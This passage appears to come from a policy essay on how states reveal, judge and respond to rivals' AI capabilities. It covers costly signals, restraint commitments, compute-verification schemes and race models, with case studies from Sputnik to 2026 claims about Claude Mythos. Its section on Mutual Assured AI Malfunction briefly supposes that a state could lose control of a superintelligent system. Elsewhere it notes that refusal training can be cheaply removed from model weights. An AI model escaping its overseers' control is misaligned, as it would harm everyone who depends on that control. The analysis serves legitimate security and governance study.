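A laboratory can also signal what it knows by protecting itself. Suppose it claims that its AI has found a weakness in a common encryption method, and replacing the laboratory's own encryption early would cost $50 million. If the weakness is real, the replacement prevents an expected loss of $200 million. If the laboratory is bluffing, the replacement prevents a loss of only $10 million, so the bluff costs a net $40 million. The laboratory can therefore make its claim more believable without publishing the attack.

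But a laboratory that has found no weakness may also replace its encryption early, because it expects someone to build a large quantum computer or because its customers insist. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the laboratory has found a weakness. If 90 percent of laboratories that had found a weakness would replace their encryption early, but only 5 percent of other laboratories would, an early replacement should raise the rival's estimate to 82 percent. After a public warning like the one American agencies gave in December 2026, perhaps 60 percent of the other laboratories would replace theirs early too, and an early replacement should raise the estimate only to 27 percent.

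Even if the rival correctly infers that the laboratory knows of a weakness, it can't tell whether the laboratory's own AI found it or whether the laboratory could exploit it. A laboratory that had heard about a foreign attack and feared it would behave the same way. The replacement can also cause countermeasure loss by revealing which method the laboratory no longer trusts. The laboratory could hide this by replacing several methods at once, but that would cost more.

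### Why restraint is harder to prove

*Restraint* means not building a capability, or not using it to threaten a rival's survival. A state may need to prove its restraint to a rival that is considering a preventive attack.

A state can prove that its AI system can break into a network by having it do so once. It's harder to prove that the system can't, because it might still succeed after a thousand failures, and the state might have a better model elsewhere. It's harder still to prove that a state won't use a capability it has, because its leaders may change their minds.

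Patell and Guest consider a future in which the United States has far more powerful AI than its adversaries. Those adversaries might fear a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the United States could get its way in every area indefinitely. Patell and Guest aren't sure such an advantage is possible, but a government that believed it was might still act out of fear.

Two problems make a promise of restraint hard to believe. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty for breaking it may seem large today but mean little once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. The *type shift problem* is that a peaceful government may be replaced by an aggressive one, or may become aggressive itself once it can easily dominate others.

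### A promise that changes the payoff

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling games to this situation. State A is going to gain a decisive advantage. It may be restrained, with nothing to gain from dominating State B, or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. In the version where A ties its hands, the game runs as follows:

1. A makes a public commitment that would cost it *m* to break.
2. B either attacks or waits. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
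3. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to dominate B. If it does, B loses V_B, and an aggressive A gains V_D − m. If it doesn't, both sides get 0.

Suppose *c* is 20, V_B is 100 and V_D is 60. If A would lose 70 by breaking the commitment, even an aggressive A would end up 10 worse off by dominating B, so B can safely wait. If A would lose only 40, an aggressive A would end up 20 better off, and B should attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that A is aggressive.

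The commitment therefore works only if the penalty *m* is at least as large as V_D. B still doesn't learn whether A is restrained or aggressive, because both types make the same promise, but B no longer needs to know. If AI raises V_D from 60 to 600, a penalty of 70 is no longer enough, and the power shift problem appears.

Sunk costs don't work in this game. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid being attacked, while an aggressive A would accept up to 80, because it would avoid the attack and also gain 60 later. Any loss large enough to deter an aggressive state from sending the signal would therefore deter a restrained one too. Installment costs have the same defect. Reich's handicaps avoid it because they hurt a bluffing state more than a truthful one.

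For the type shift problem, let *p* be the chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage. Patell and Guest calculate that B should wait only if *p* is at most *c*/V_B, which is 0.2 here. This assumes that the new leaders would break the commitment. They would keep it if the penalty still exceeded anything they could gain by breaking it.

It's difficult to create such a large penalty through reputation alone. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries would also find it harder to punish a state that no longer needed them. But there is some evidence that reputation matters. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that the penalty for breaking a promise can make reassurances more credible.

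### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest also consider measures that would create a larger penalty or make an attack impossible. They call the second kind *foreclosure guarantees*.

The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise not to attack. This is a reducible cost, because the United States loses the chips only if it attacks. But the United States might be able to take them back by force, or might by then be so rich that it didn't need them. Patell and Guest suggest pledging something that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

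Another idea is an *active shield*, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Each side would want to be able to fool its sensors. A weapon that switches itself off when it enters the rival's territory would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Either kind would have to make up most of the arsenal, or the state could still attack with its other weapons.

A third mechanism would automatically punish a first strike, for example by cutting power to the attacker's own military data centres. But a false alarm could do enormous damage, and an enemy might try to cause one.

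The United States could also build AI models that lack dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them against other countries. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and someone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse. A model might also help design an unrestricted successor, or a new weapon that works without AI.

Some measures need no new technology. The government could require developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. Patell and Guest think that each measure would be weak alone but that several together might help.

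They doubt that even a large package would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. A less certain rival would need less reassurance. Suppose B in the game thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that A would get it, and a 90 percent chance that A would then dominate B. The overall risk of domination is 22.5 percent, slightly above the 20 percent at which B attacks. If A could lower B's 90 percent estimate to 75 percent, the overall risk would fall below 19 percent. If B were certain that the advantage was possible and that A would get it, A would have to lower that estimate from 90 to 20 percent.

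But a measure meant to reassure B can also cause an existence leak. Patell and Guest warn that new oversight rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are on the way. In the example, if the measures that reduced the last figure to 75 percent also raised to 65 percent B's belief that a decisive advantage is possible, they would increase the overall risk of an attack to about 24 percent.

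### Inspections that reveal too much

States could agree to limit the computing they use to train powerful AI, instead of promising not to use it. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are easier to detect than a change in a model's behaviour.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states seldom make arms control agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned to attack or build more weapons.

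Suppose a state would gain 70 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught. To deter it, monitoring must have at least a 70 percent chance of catching it. Suppose also that the monitoring state would break the agreement if it learned secrets worth more than 20. The table compares three levels of access to a data centre.

| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of secrets learned at a commercial site | Value of secrets learned at a site the military also uses |
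|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Site visits | 75% | 10 | 30 |
| Site visits and complete computer records | 95% | 25 | 60 |

Site visits would work at the commercial data centre. Nothing would work at the shared one, even if both states wanted an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Baliga and Sjöström argue that Saddam may also have wanted to keep his enemies uncertain about his weapons.

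States have had more success with arms control when they could check compliance from outside or when inspections gave away little. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not their armies or air forces. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia had an arrangement for 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats this arrangement as a precedent for AI.

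### Checking limits on AI training

AI data centres are large and visible, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same machines may do commercial, intelligence and military work. Inspectors checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its research. Daley wants equipment that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors have kept.

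Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, each with gaps:

- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that passes between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The two sides wouldn't need a processor they both trusted, but the method can't find a data centre that nobody has declared.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that could keep accounts of their work and so prove that they had not performed certain operations. The security in today's chips falls well short of what would stop a government that has the chips in its possession.
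- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that measuring electricity use from outside puts only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors get more access.

Better technology won't necessarily make an agreement easier. Daley warns that AI can help inspectors catch more cheating but also work out more secrets from the same records. A state that expects this may allow less access, and its rival will then be less sure that it is complying.

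Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

A limit on computing only roughly limits capability. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, as they did for language models from 2012 to 2023, a training run within a fixed limit would achieve as much in two years as one eight times larger would today. Inspectors would also have to detect a forbidden run before it finished, because a state could copy the trained model and hide it.

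*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what they would do about a violation. Without a credible response, even perfect detection might not deter cheating.

### Does restraint concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a war with a nearly equal power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. This is their reply to the objection that the United States would give its adversaries a valuable concession and get little in return. The United States would give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. It made similar choices at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a nuclear war.

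The reply is convincing for a government that doesn't want to dominate its rivals. In the game above, a restrained A gains nothing from domination, so it loses nothing by giving up that option, and it avoids an attack in which it would lose 20. An aggressive A expects to gain 60 if B doesn't attack, so it would do better to keep the option of domination unless it thought the chance of an attack was above 75 percent.

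A state that shows it can bind itself may also face further demands. A rival that has obtained a promise to respect its sovereignty might threaten war again to get a promise about trade or territory. Patell and Guest leave open how to limit such commitments to reasonable demands. They also leave open whether several countries could bind themselves jointly, which might make stronger measures possible and would partly answer the objection that only one side is making concessions.

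## When a revelation speeds up the race

A rival convinced by a demonstration may speed up its own AI work instead of backing down. If it also takes less care over safety, both sides could suffer, because a powerful AI system that goes wrong may harm other countries as well as the one that built it. A rival that thinks it can't catch up could attack instead.

### A race in which safety slows you down

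*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster.

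A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that ability matters more than taking risks.

The teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

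| μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, for example, the leading team might have a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half of that, or 0.75, so the risk is 25 percent whoever the rival is. If both capabilities are public, its best safety level equals its lead, up to complete safety. Against a rival at 1.2, the lead is 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. Against a rival at 0.2, the lead is 1.3, which is large enough for the leader to choose complete safety. Making capabilities public therefore raises the risk when the teams are close and lowers it when they are far apart.

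More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the second row rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent.

Ignorance is safest in this model, but a laboratory can hardly avoid finding out what its own systems can do. In practice, it must choose whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public, and the last row shows that secrecy can be more dangerous than openness when enmity is lower.

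### What makes a race decisive

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states race, and the chance that one of them wins depends on how far its score is ahead of the other's:

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and 98 percent if *m* is 20. If *m* is 0, a state has a 50 percent chance whatever its lead.

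The atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists in rival countries kept publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more on the project and, according to the paper, gave less weight to safety.

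In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, private knowledge is the most dangerous case when *m* is below 6, and public knowledge is when *m* is above 6. States that know they are evenly matched gain a lot by cutting corners in a decisive race, but very little when luck matters more. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which suspect they are behind and gamble to catch up.

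Mistaken fear of a rival can also speed up a race. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Openness may add little danger in this example, even in a very decisive race. If the state with the higher score always wins, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49 percent whether knowledge is private or public. The table above shows that the difference is larger when ability matters more.

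### How far the models apply to AI

It's unclear how decisive the race in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and progress is predictable. AI partly fits this description, because models have improved steadily as developers have used more computing power. But in January 2025 DeepSeek, which had far fewer resources than its American competitors, surprised American officials and developers with its R1 model.

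Experts disagree in a similar way about real policy. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners.

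Several assumptions limit what the models can tell a state that is considering a demonstration:

- Each state's capability is fixed, so a revelation can't help a rival copy anything or persuade it to spend more.
- Both states know how decisive the race is.
- Neither state chooses what to reveal. Public knowledge means that both capabilities are known, whereas a real demonstration may inform only one side.
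- In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause one too, for example through dangerous tests, both sides take less care and the risk rises.

The first assumption matters most here. A real demonstration also causes an existence leak, so it could speed up a rival even in a race where the model's results favour openness. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

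### A large lead may invite an attack

In these models, a state that learns it is far behind usually stops taking risks, because it has little chance of winning. But the models don't include any way for it to attack the leader.

Suppose it does. The weaker state values winning at 100 and the leader's victory at 10. An attack on the leader's data centres has an even chance of bringing the two sides level, and otherwise changes nothing. For simplicity, neither side has accidents.

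| Weaker state's chance of winning if it waits | Value of waiting | Value of attacking, before costs | Highest cost at which an attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46 | 50.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 28 | 41.5 | 13.5 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 34.75 | 20.25 |

Demonstrating a larger lead can therefore make the rival less likely to cut corners but more willing to attack. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, reaches a similar conclusion from Fearon's theory. Knowing more about each other's AI probably makes countries less likely to go to war, but learning more about a rival's progress may also make a country more frightened.

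Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states will respond to this danger with sabotage. Their concern is *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A rival would have reason to stop a state from building it because the state might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate everyone else.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They could start by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally fire missiles. Burying a data centre would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it still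 wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

Governments have considered such attacks before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme, though it didn't do so.

The paper recommends that states agree in advance which acts would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. The clearest warning sign it identifies is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Even a tenfold increase in the speed of research would fit a decade of progress into a year. On this view, a laboratory that demonstrated fully automated research would be showing its rivals that it had reached the point at which they should intervene.

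### Can a rival see enough?

Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can tell what the other is building. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more, as it did with DeepSeek's R1. A government could also miss a breakthrough because it has many laboratories to watch, or have too little time to react to one. Spying on a project to judge its progress also looks much like spying to steal its work.

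Errors could be dangerous in both directions. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake the service for a superintelligence project and sabotage it. The United States might also fail to notice a real superintelligence project.

Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency recognises 90 percent of these but also raises a false alarm about 10 percent of ordinary projects. Only about a third of its warnings would be correct. If its government sabotaged every project it was warned about, about two thirds of its targets would be harmless.

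Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Its rival might also be afraid to attack for fear of retaliation. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

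Hendrycks replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), without his two original co-authors. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that this would be true of any race for superintelligence. They cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also think that warnings can work without exact limits. For example, no country has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely how it would respond.

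The reply is right that the uncertainty would exist anyway. But a government that has adopted sabotage as a policy is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that treats it as a last resort. The policy also depends on the transparency it is supposed to encourage. Until inspections exist, each side has to rely on espionage, and a voluntary demonstration is one of the few ways to correct a rival's mistake.

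### Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example of what happens when a public demonstration shows that two rivals are close. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The United States already had a satellite programme but had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After Sputnik, he gave the delayed American programme more priority. One American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958.

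Engineers could not have developed the rocket and the satellite from nothing in under four months, so Sputnik mainly affected the timing of that first response. It probably had more influence on later spending. The United States founded NASA in 1958, and from 1964 to 1966 the agency took more than 4 percent of the federal budget. It's hard to imagine Congress spending so much unless the Soviet Union had appeared to be winning. But Sputnik can't explain the whole amount, because in 1961 the Soviet Union also put the first person into orbit and President Kennedy promised a Moon landing.

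The case is less informative about safety, because it shows that a demonstration can make a rival hurry and spend, while the model is about whether a rival takes more risks.

In the month of the Sputnik launch, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had four, compared with 40 in the United States.

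Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing the facts. But it would have had to admit that it was weak. The facts also might not have been enough, since the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965 and so built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Khrushchev's boast helps explain why the Americans hurried at first, but not why they built so many.

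### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen. Two months later the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Many people have connected these events. In *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment." Go is an ancient Chinese game, so the victories attracted much attention in China. Chinese military researchers also studied AlphaGo closely.

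But China was already moving in this direction. Its Made in China 2025 programme for advanced industry dates from 2015, and AI Frontiers suggests that the United States has probably watched Chinese AI closely since then. In May 2016, two months after the match in Seoul, the Chinese government published a three-year plan for AI, which officials had probably begun before they knew the result. Other countries were making plans too, and the United States published a national strategy for AI research that October.

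China's national AI plan was published only two months after Ke Jie's defeat, too soon for that defeat to have been the reason for it. Lee Sedol's defeat may have persuaded Chinese leaders to act sooner or to set more ambitious goals, but the evidence doesn't show that China would have had no plan if AlphaGo had lost. Government drafts from before March 2016 would be much better evidence than the order of events.

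### How China reacted to Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was more clearly a deliberate revelation. Most Chinese commentators seem to have believed the company, even though some people in China see Claude as "anti-China AI." ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, describes a mood of slightly grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting Anthropic's claims.

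One Chinese security researcher joked that if the claims were true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. The researcher also expected AI to let people with little skill carry out attacks that once took experts months.

Other commentators worried that Chinese companies were being shut out. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC pointed out that these companies were not included in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. They would have to find and repair flaws themselves, even though important Chinese industries relied on the same software. The technology outlet Founder Park argued that laboratories trailing the leaders couldn't distil a model they couldn't use. Being shut out may have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop a similar system.

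Chinese officials also became worried. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that they saw Mythos as a possible offensive cyber weapon before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. They also resented having no access to it. They were preparing possible sanctions on American AI companies in case the United States acted first.

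None of this proves that the announcement made Chinese laboratories work faster. They were already trying hard to catch up, as Anthropic's earlier accusations of distillation suggest. (The next section looks at claims that Chinese systems now match Mythos.)

### Did Mythos bring the two governments back to talks?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and two years later they hadn't held another round. On April 24, 2026, 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* calls Mythos one very important reason for the change.

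In that account, the announcement alarmed the American government at least as much as the Chinese one. The United States might want to review powerful models before release or keep them away from criminals, but either measure would achieve little if Chinese laboratories released similar models without checks. Anthropic's chief executive had said Chinese systems might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos.

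The shrinking gap would have given the United States a reason to talk even without Mythos, and the two leaders were going to meet anyway. Mythos probably affected when AI returned to the agenda and which dangers the officials discussed, but it's less clear that they would have ignored AI without it.

The link was weaker by September. On September 14, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American debate about AI dangers as "fear-mongering," according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The same day, Trump rejected the need for controls. Yet at a meeting in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that they planned a further exchange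 for November.

By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest over safety, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. American and Chinese experts had also been meeting informally to discuss shared dangers (Ruwitch, 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*). Any of these could have contributed to the agreement.

### When to expect deterrence, racing or negotiation

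A revelation is most likely to deter a rival when it shows a specific danger that the rival can avoid, such as retaliation for a cyberattack, and doesn't threaten the rival's survival. A government with secure nuclear forces can tolerate a rival's lead more easily if it agrees with James Fearon, who argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI won't make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still attack.

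A rival is more likely to race if it learns that it is close behind, if it has the chips and staff to go faster, and if it expects extra effort to be worthwhile. A state that fears this could reveal only whether its capabilities pass a certain threshold, instead of giving exact figures.

Negotiation is more likely to succeed when both sides fear the same accidents or criminals, and when the leader expects to lose its advantage soon. Some Chinese observers quoted by Geopolitechs believe that the United States seeks talks when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. They may therefore take an American offer of talks as a sign of weakness. Others worry that joint tests would let American intelligence study Chinese models. Narrow agreements, such as one on reporting incidents, avoid some of these problems because neither side has to open its systems to the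 other.

The danger of a preventive attack is greatest when the lead is large and growing, sabotage takes few resources, and the rival expects to be dominated. A leading state in that position should have its reassurances ready before it demonstrates anything. If it offers them only after the rival has become alarmed, the rival may suspect that the leader is stalling.

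## Judging a rival's claim

A government that hears a rival's claim about AI can make two mistakes. It can waste money or make concessions because of a capability that doesn't exist, or it can dismiss a real one and leave itself exposed. It can reduce both risks by working through the claim in four steps:

1. **Name the exact claim.** "Our AI matches Mythos" might mean that it finds as many flaws, that it finds flaws as well hidden, or that it can turn them into attacks. It might describe a model on its own or a model working with human experts.
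2. **Ask who could have faked the evidence, and at what price.** A company can put any number in a press release for nothing. Faking a break-in to a network that the receiver built would take a team of skilled hackers.
3. **Look for what was not shown.** This includes failed attempts, human help and anything else a real capability would normally leave behind.
4. **Update by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.** Evidence that a bluffer could produce just as easily should change nothing.

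### A worked update

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival's AI can break into well-defended networks. The rival then gives a successful demonstration, which it would manage 90 percent of the time if its AI had that capability.

Of 100 hypothetical rivals making this claim, 20 have the capability, and 18 of those pass the test. If bluffers pass 30 percent of the time, 24 of the other 80 pass too. Since 18 of the 42 that pass have the capability, the government should raise its estimate that a passing rival has it from 20 percent to 43 percent. If bluffers pass 5 percent of the time, only four of them pass, and the estimate should rise to 82 percent.

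| Demonstration | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|
| Bluffers pass 30% of the time | 43% |
| The same, but a real capability always passes | 45% |
| Bluffers pass 5% of the time | 82% |
| The same, but the rival makes five attempts in private and shows only a success | 52% |
| The rival passes two independent tests, each of which bluffers pass 30% of the time | 69% |

The government gains far more by making the test harder to fake than by making it easier for a genuine system to pass. It also needs to know how many attempts the rival made. A second test helps only if the method used to fake the first wouldn't also work on the second.

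### Bombers and missiles

In July 1955 American observers at an air show near Moscow saw what looked like 28 new long-range Bison bombers. According to the usual account, there were only 18, ten of which flew past, turned around out of sight, and came back with the other eight. The following year American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

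The trick required little more than some fuel. Even if the Americans had counted the aircraft overhead correctly, they would have learned little about how many more the Soviet factories were going to build, which was what they needed to know. Much of their error came from their own assumptions about Soviet production. American U-2 spy planes provided better evidence. They began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956 and found far fewer bombers than expected.

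Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were harder to judge because they were partly true. The Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik. This proved that it could build such a missile, but not that it was building hundreds. The missiles needed enormous launch pads served by railways, and American spy planes and satellites found very few of these pads.

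A government that has seen through a bluff has to decide whether to say so. Mahnken compares this with the choice between revealing and hiding a weapon, and notes that President Kennedy let Khrushchev know that the United States was ahead. A senior Pentagon official said so publicly in October 1961. This made Khrushchev's boasts useless, but the Soviet Union still had a real weakness to correct. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think the Soviet shortage of long-range missiles was one of the reasons.

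### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In June 1984 an American interceptor hit a dummy warhead high above the Pacific. It was the fourth test in the Homing Overlay Experiment, and the first three had failed. In 1993 The New York Times reported claims by former officials that the army had rigged the successful test by putting a radio beacon on the target.

Investigations by the Defense Department and Congress's auditors found no evidence that the hit was fake, but they confirmed that there had been a plan to deceive the Soviet Union. In early tests the target carried explosives that would go off if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The interceptors missed by too much for this to work, and the Pentagon dropped the plan before the fourth test.

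The auditors also found that the army had made the target easier to find by heating it and turning it sideways. The interceptor did hit a target in space, but under conditions an enemy would be unlikely to provide. A Soviet analyst could have accepted the hit as genuine and still doubted that the system would stop a real attack.

Other governments have reason to expect more American deception of this kind. Mahnken recommends that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities that may not exist, especially in poorly understood areas of science. A Chinese official who has read this advice may discount a true American claim about AI.

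### Capabilities that states hide

A rival may also deny or understate what it has. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, blamed infected meat. Several American scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found this explanation plausible.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that worked out where the victims had been. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team interviewed families and examined graves. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. This pattern was strong evidence of a leak because airborne spores would usually produce it and infected meat hardly ever would.

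A state can also say nothing. Mahnken's example is Perimetr, a real Soviet system similar to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Moscow kept it secret for some time after building it. China long concealed new weapons under a policy known as "hide and bide", though it has since displayed many of them in parades.

A rival's silence should reassure a government less if that rival would be likely to keep an impressive system secret. Suppose the government again starts with a 20 percent estimate that the rival has such a system. A company would probably advertise it. If the company would stay silent only 20 percent of the time, its silence should lower the estimate to about 5 percent. If a military laboratory with the same system would stay silent 95 percent of the time, its silence should lower the estimate only to 19 percent. The security expert Alex Stamos makes a similar point about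 China in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, warning that it may well have very good models that it keeps private.

### Tulongfeng

On June 24, 2026, the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology presented Tulongfeng, an AI system for finding software flaws. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said Tulongfeng was as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws and better in some respects.

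Zhou was describing a whole system. According to Quartz (2026), he admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability. He said 360 made up for this by combining several AI agents with its own data and security expertise. The weaker model doesn't refute the claim, because the software around a model can make a large difference. But it's unclear how much of the work 360's human experts did.

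The main evidence was a count of 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent. Reuters couldn't verify these figures. A large security company could find 105 serious flaws without an AI as good as Mythos. The count also doesn't show how long the search took or how many false alarms it produced.

360 also had a lot to gain. It sells security products, and The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that Zhou compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and argued that China needed an equivalent deterrent.

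An earlier claim gives another reason for caution. In the spring, 360 said its AI had found almost 1,000 flaws, including one in the core of Windows. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* notes that Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding the Windows flaw. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who analysed 360's statements, thought the company's AI sped up parts of the work but did not appear to match the reasoning described for Mythos. But he told Insurance Journal (2026) that the underlying capabilities were maturing, even if 360 had overstated some of them.

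The lack of public detail is weaker evidence against 360 than it would be against an American company. Chinese law requires researchers to report flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly, so there might be little public detail even if 360's system is genuine.

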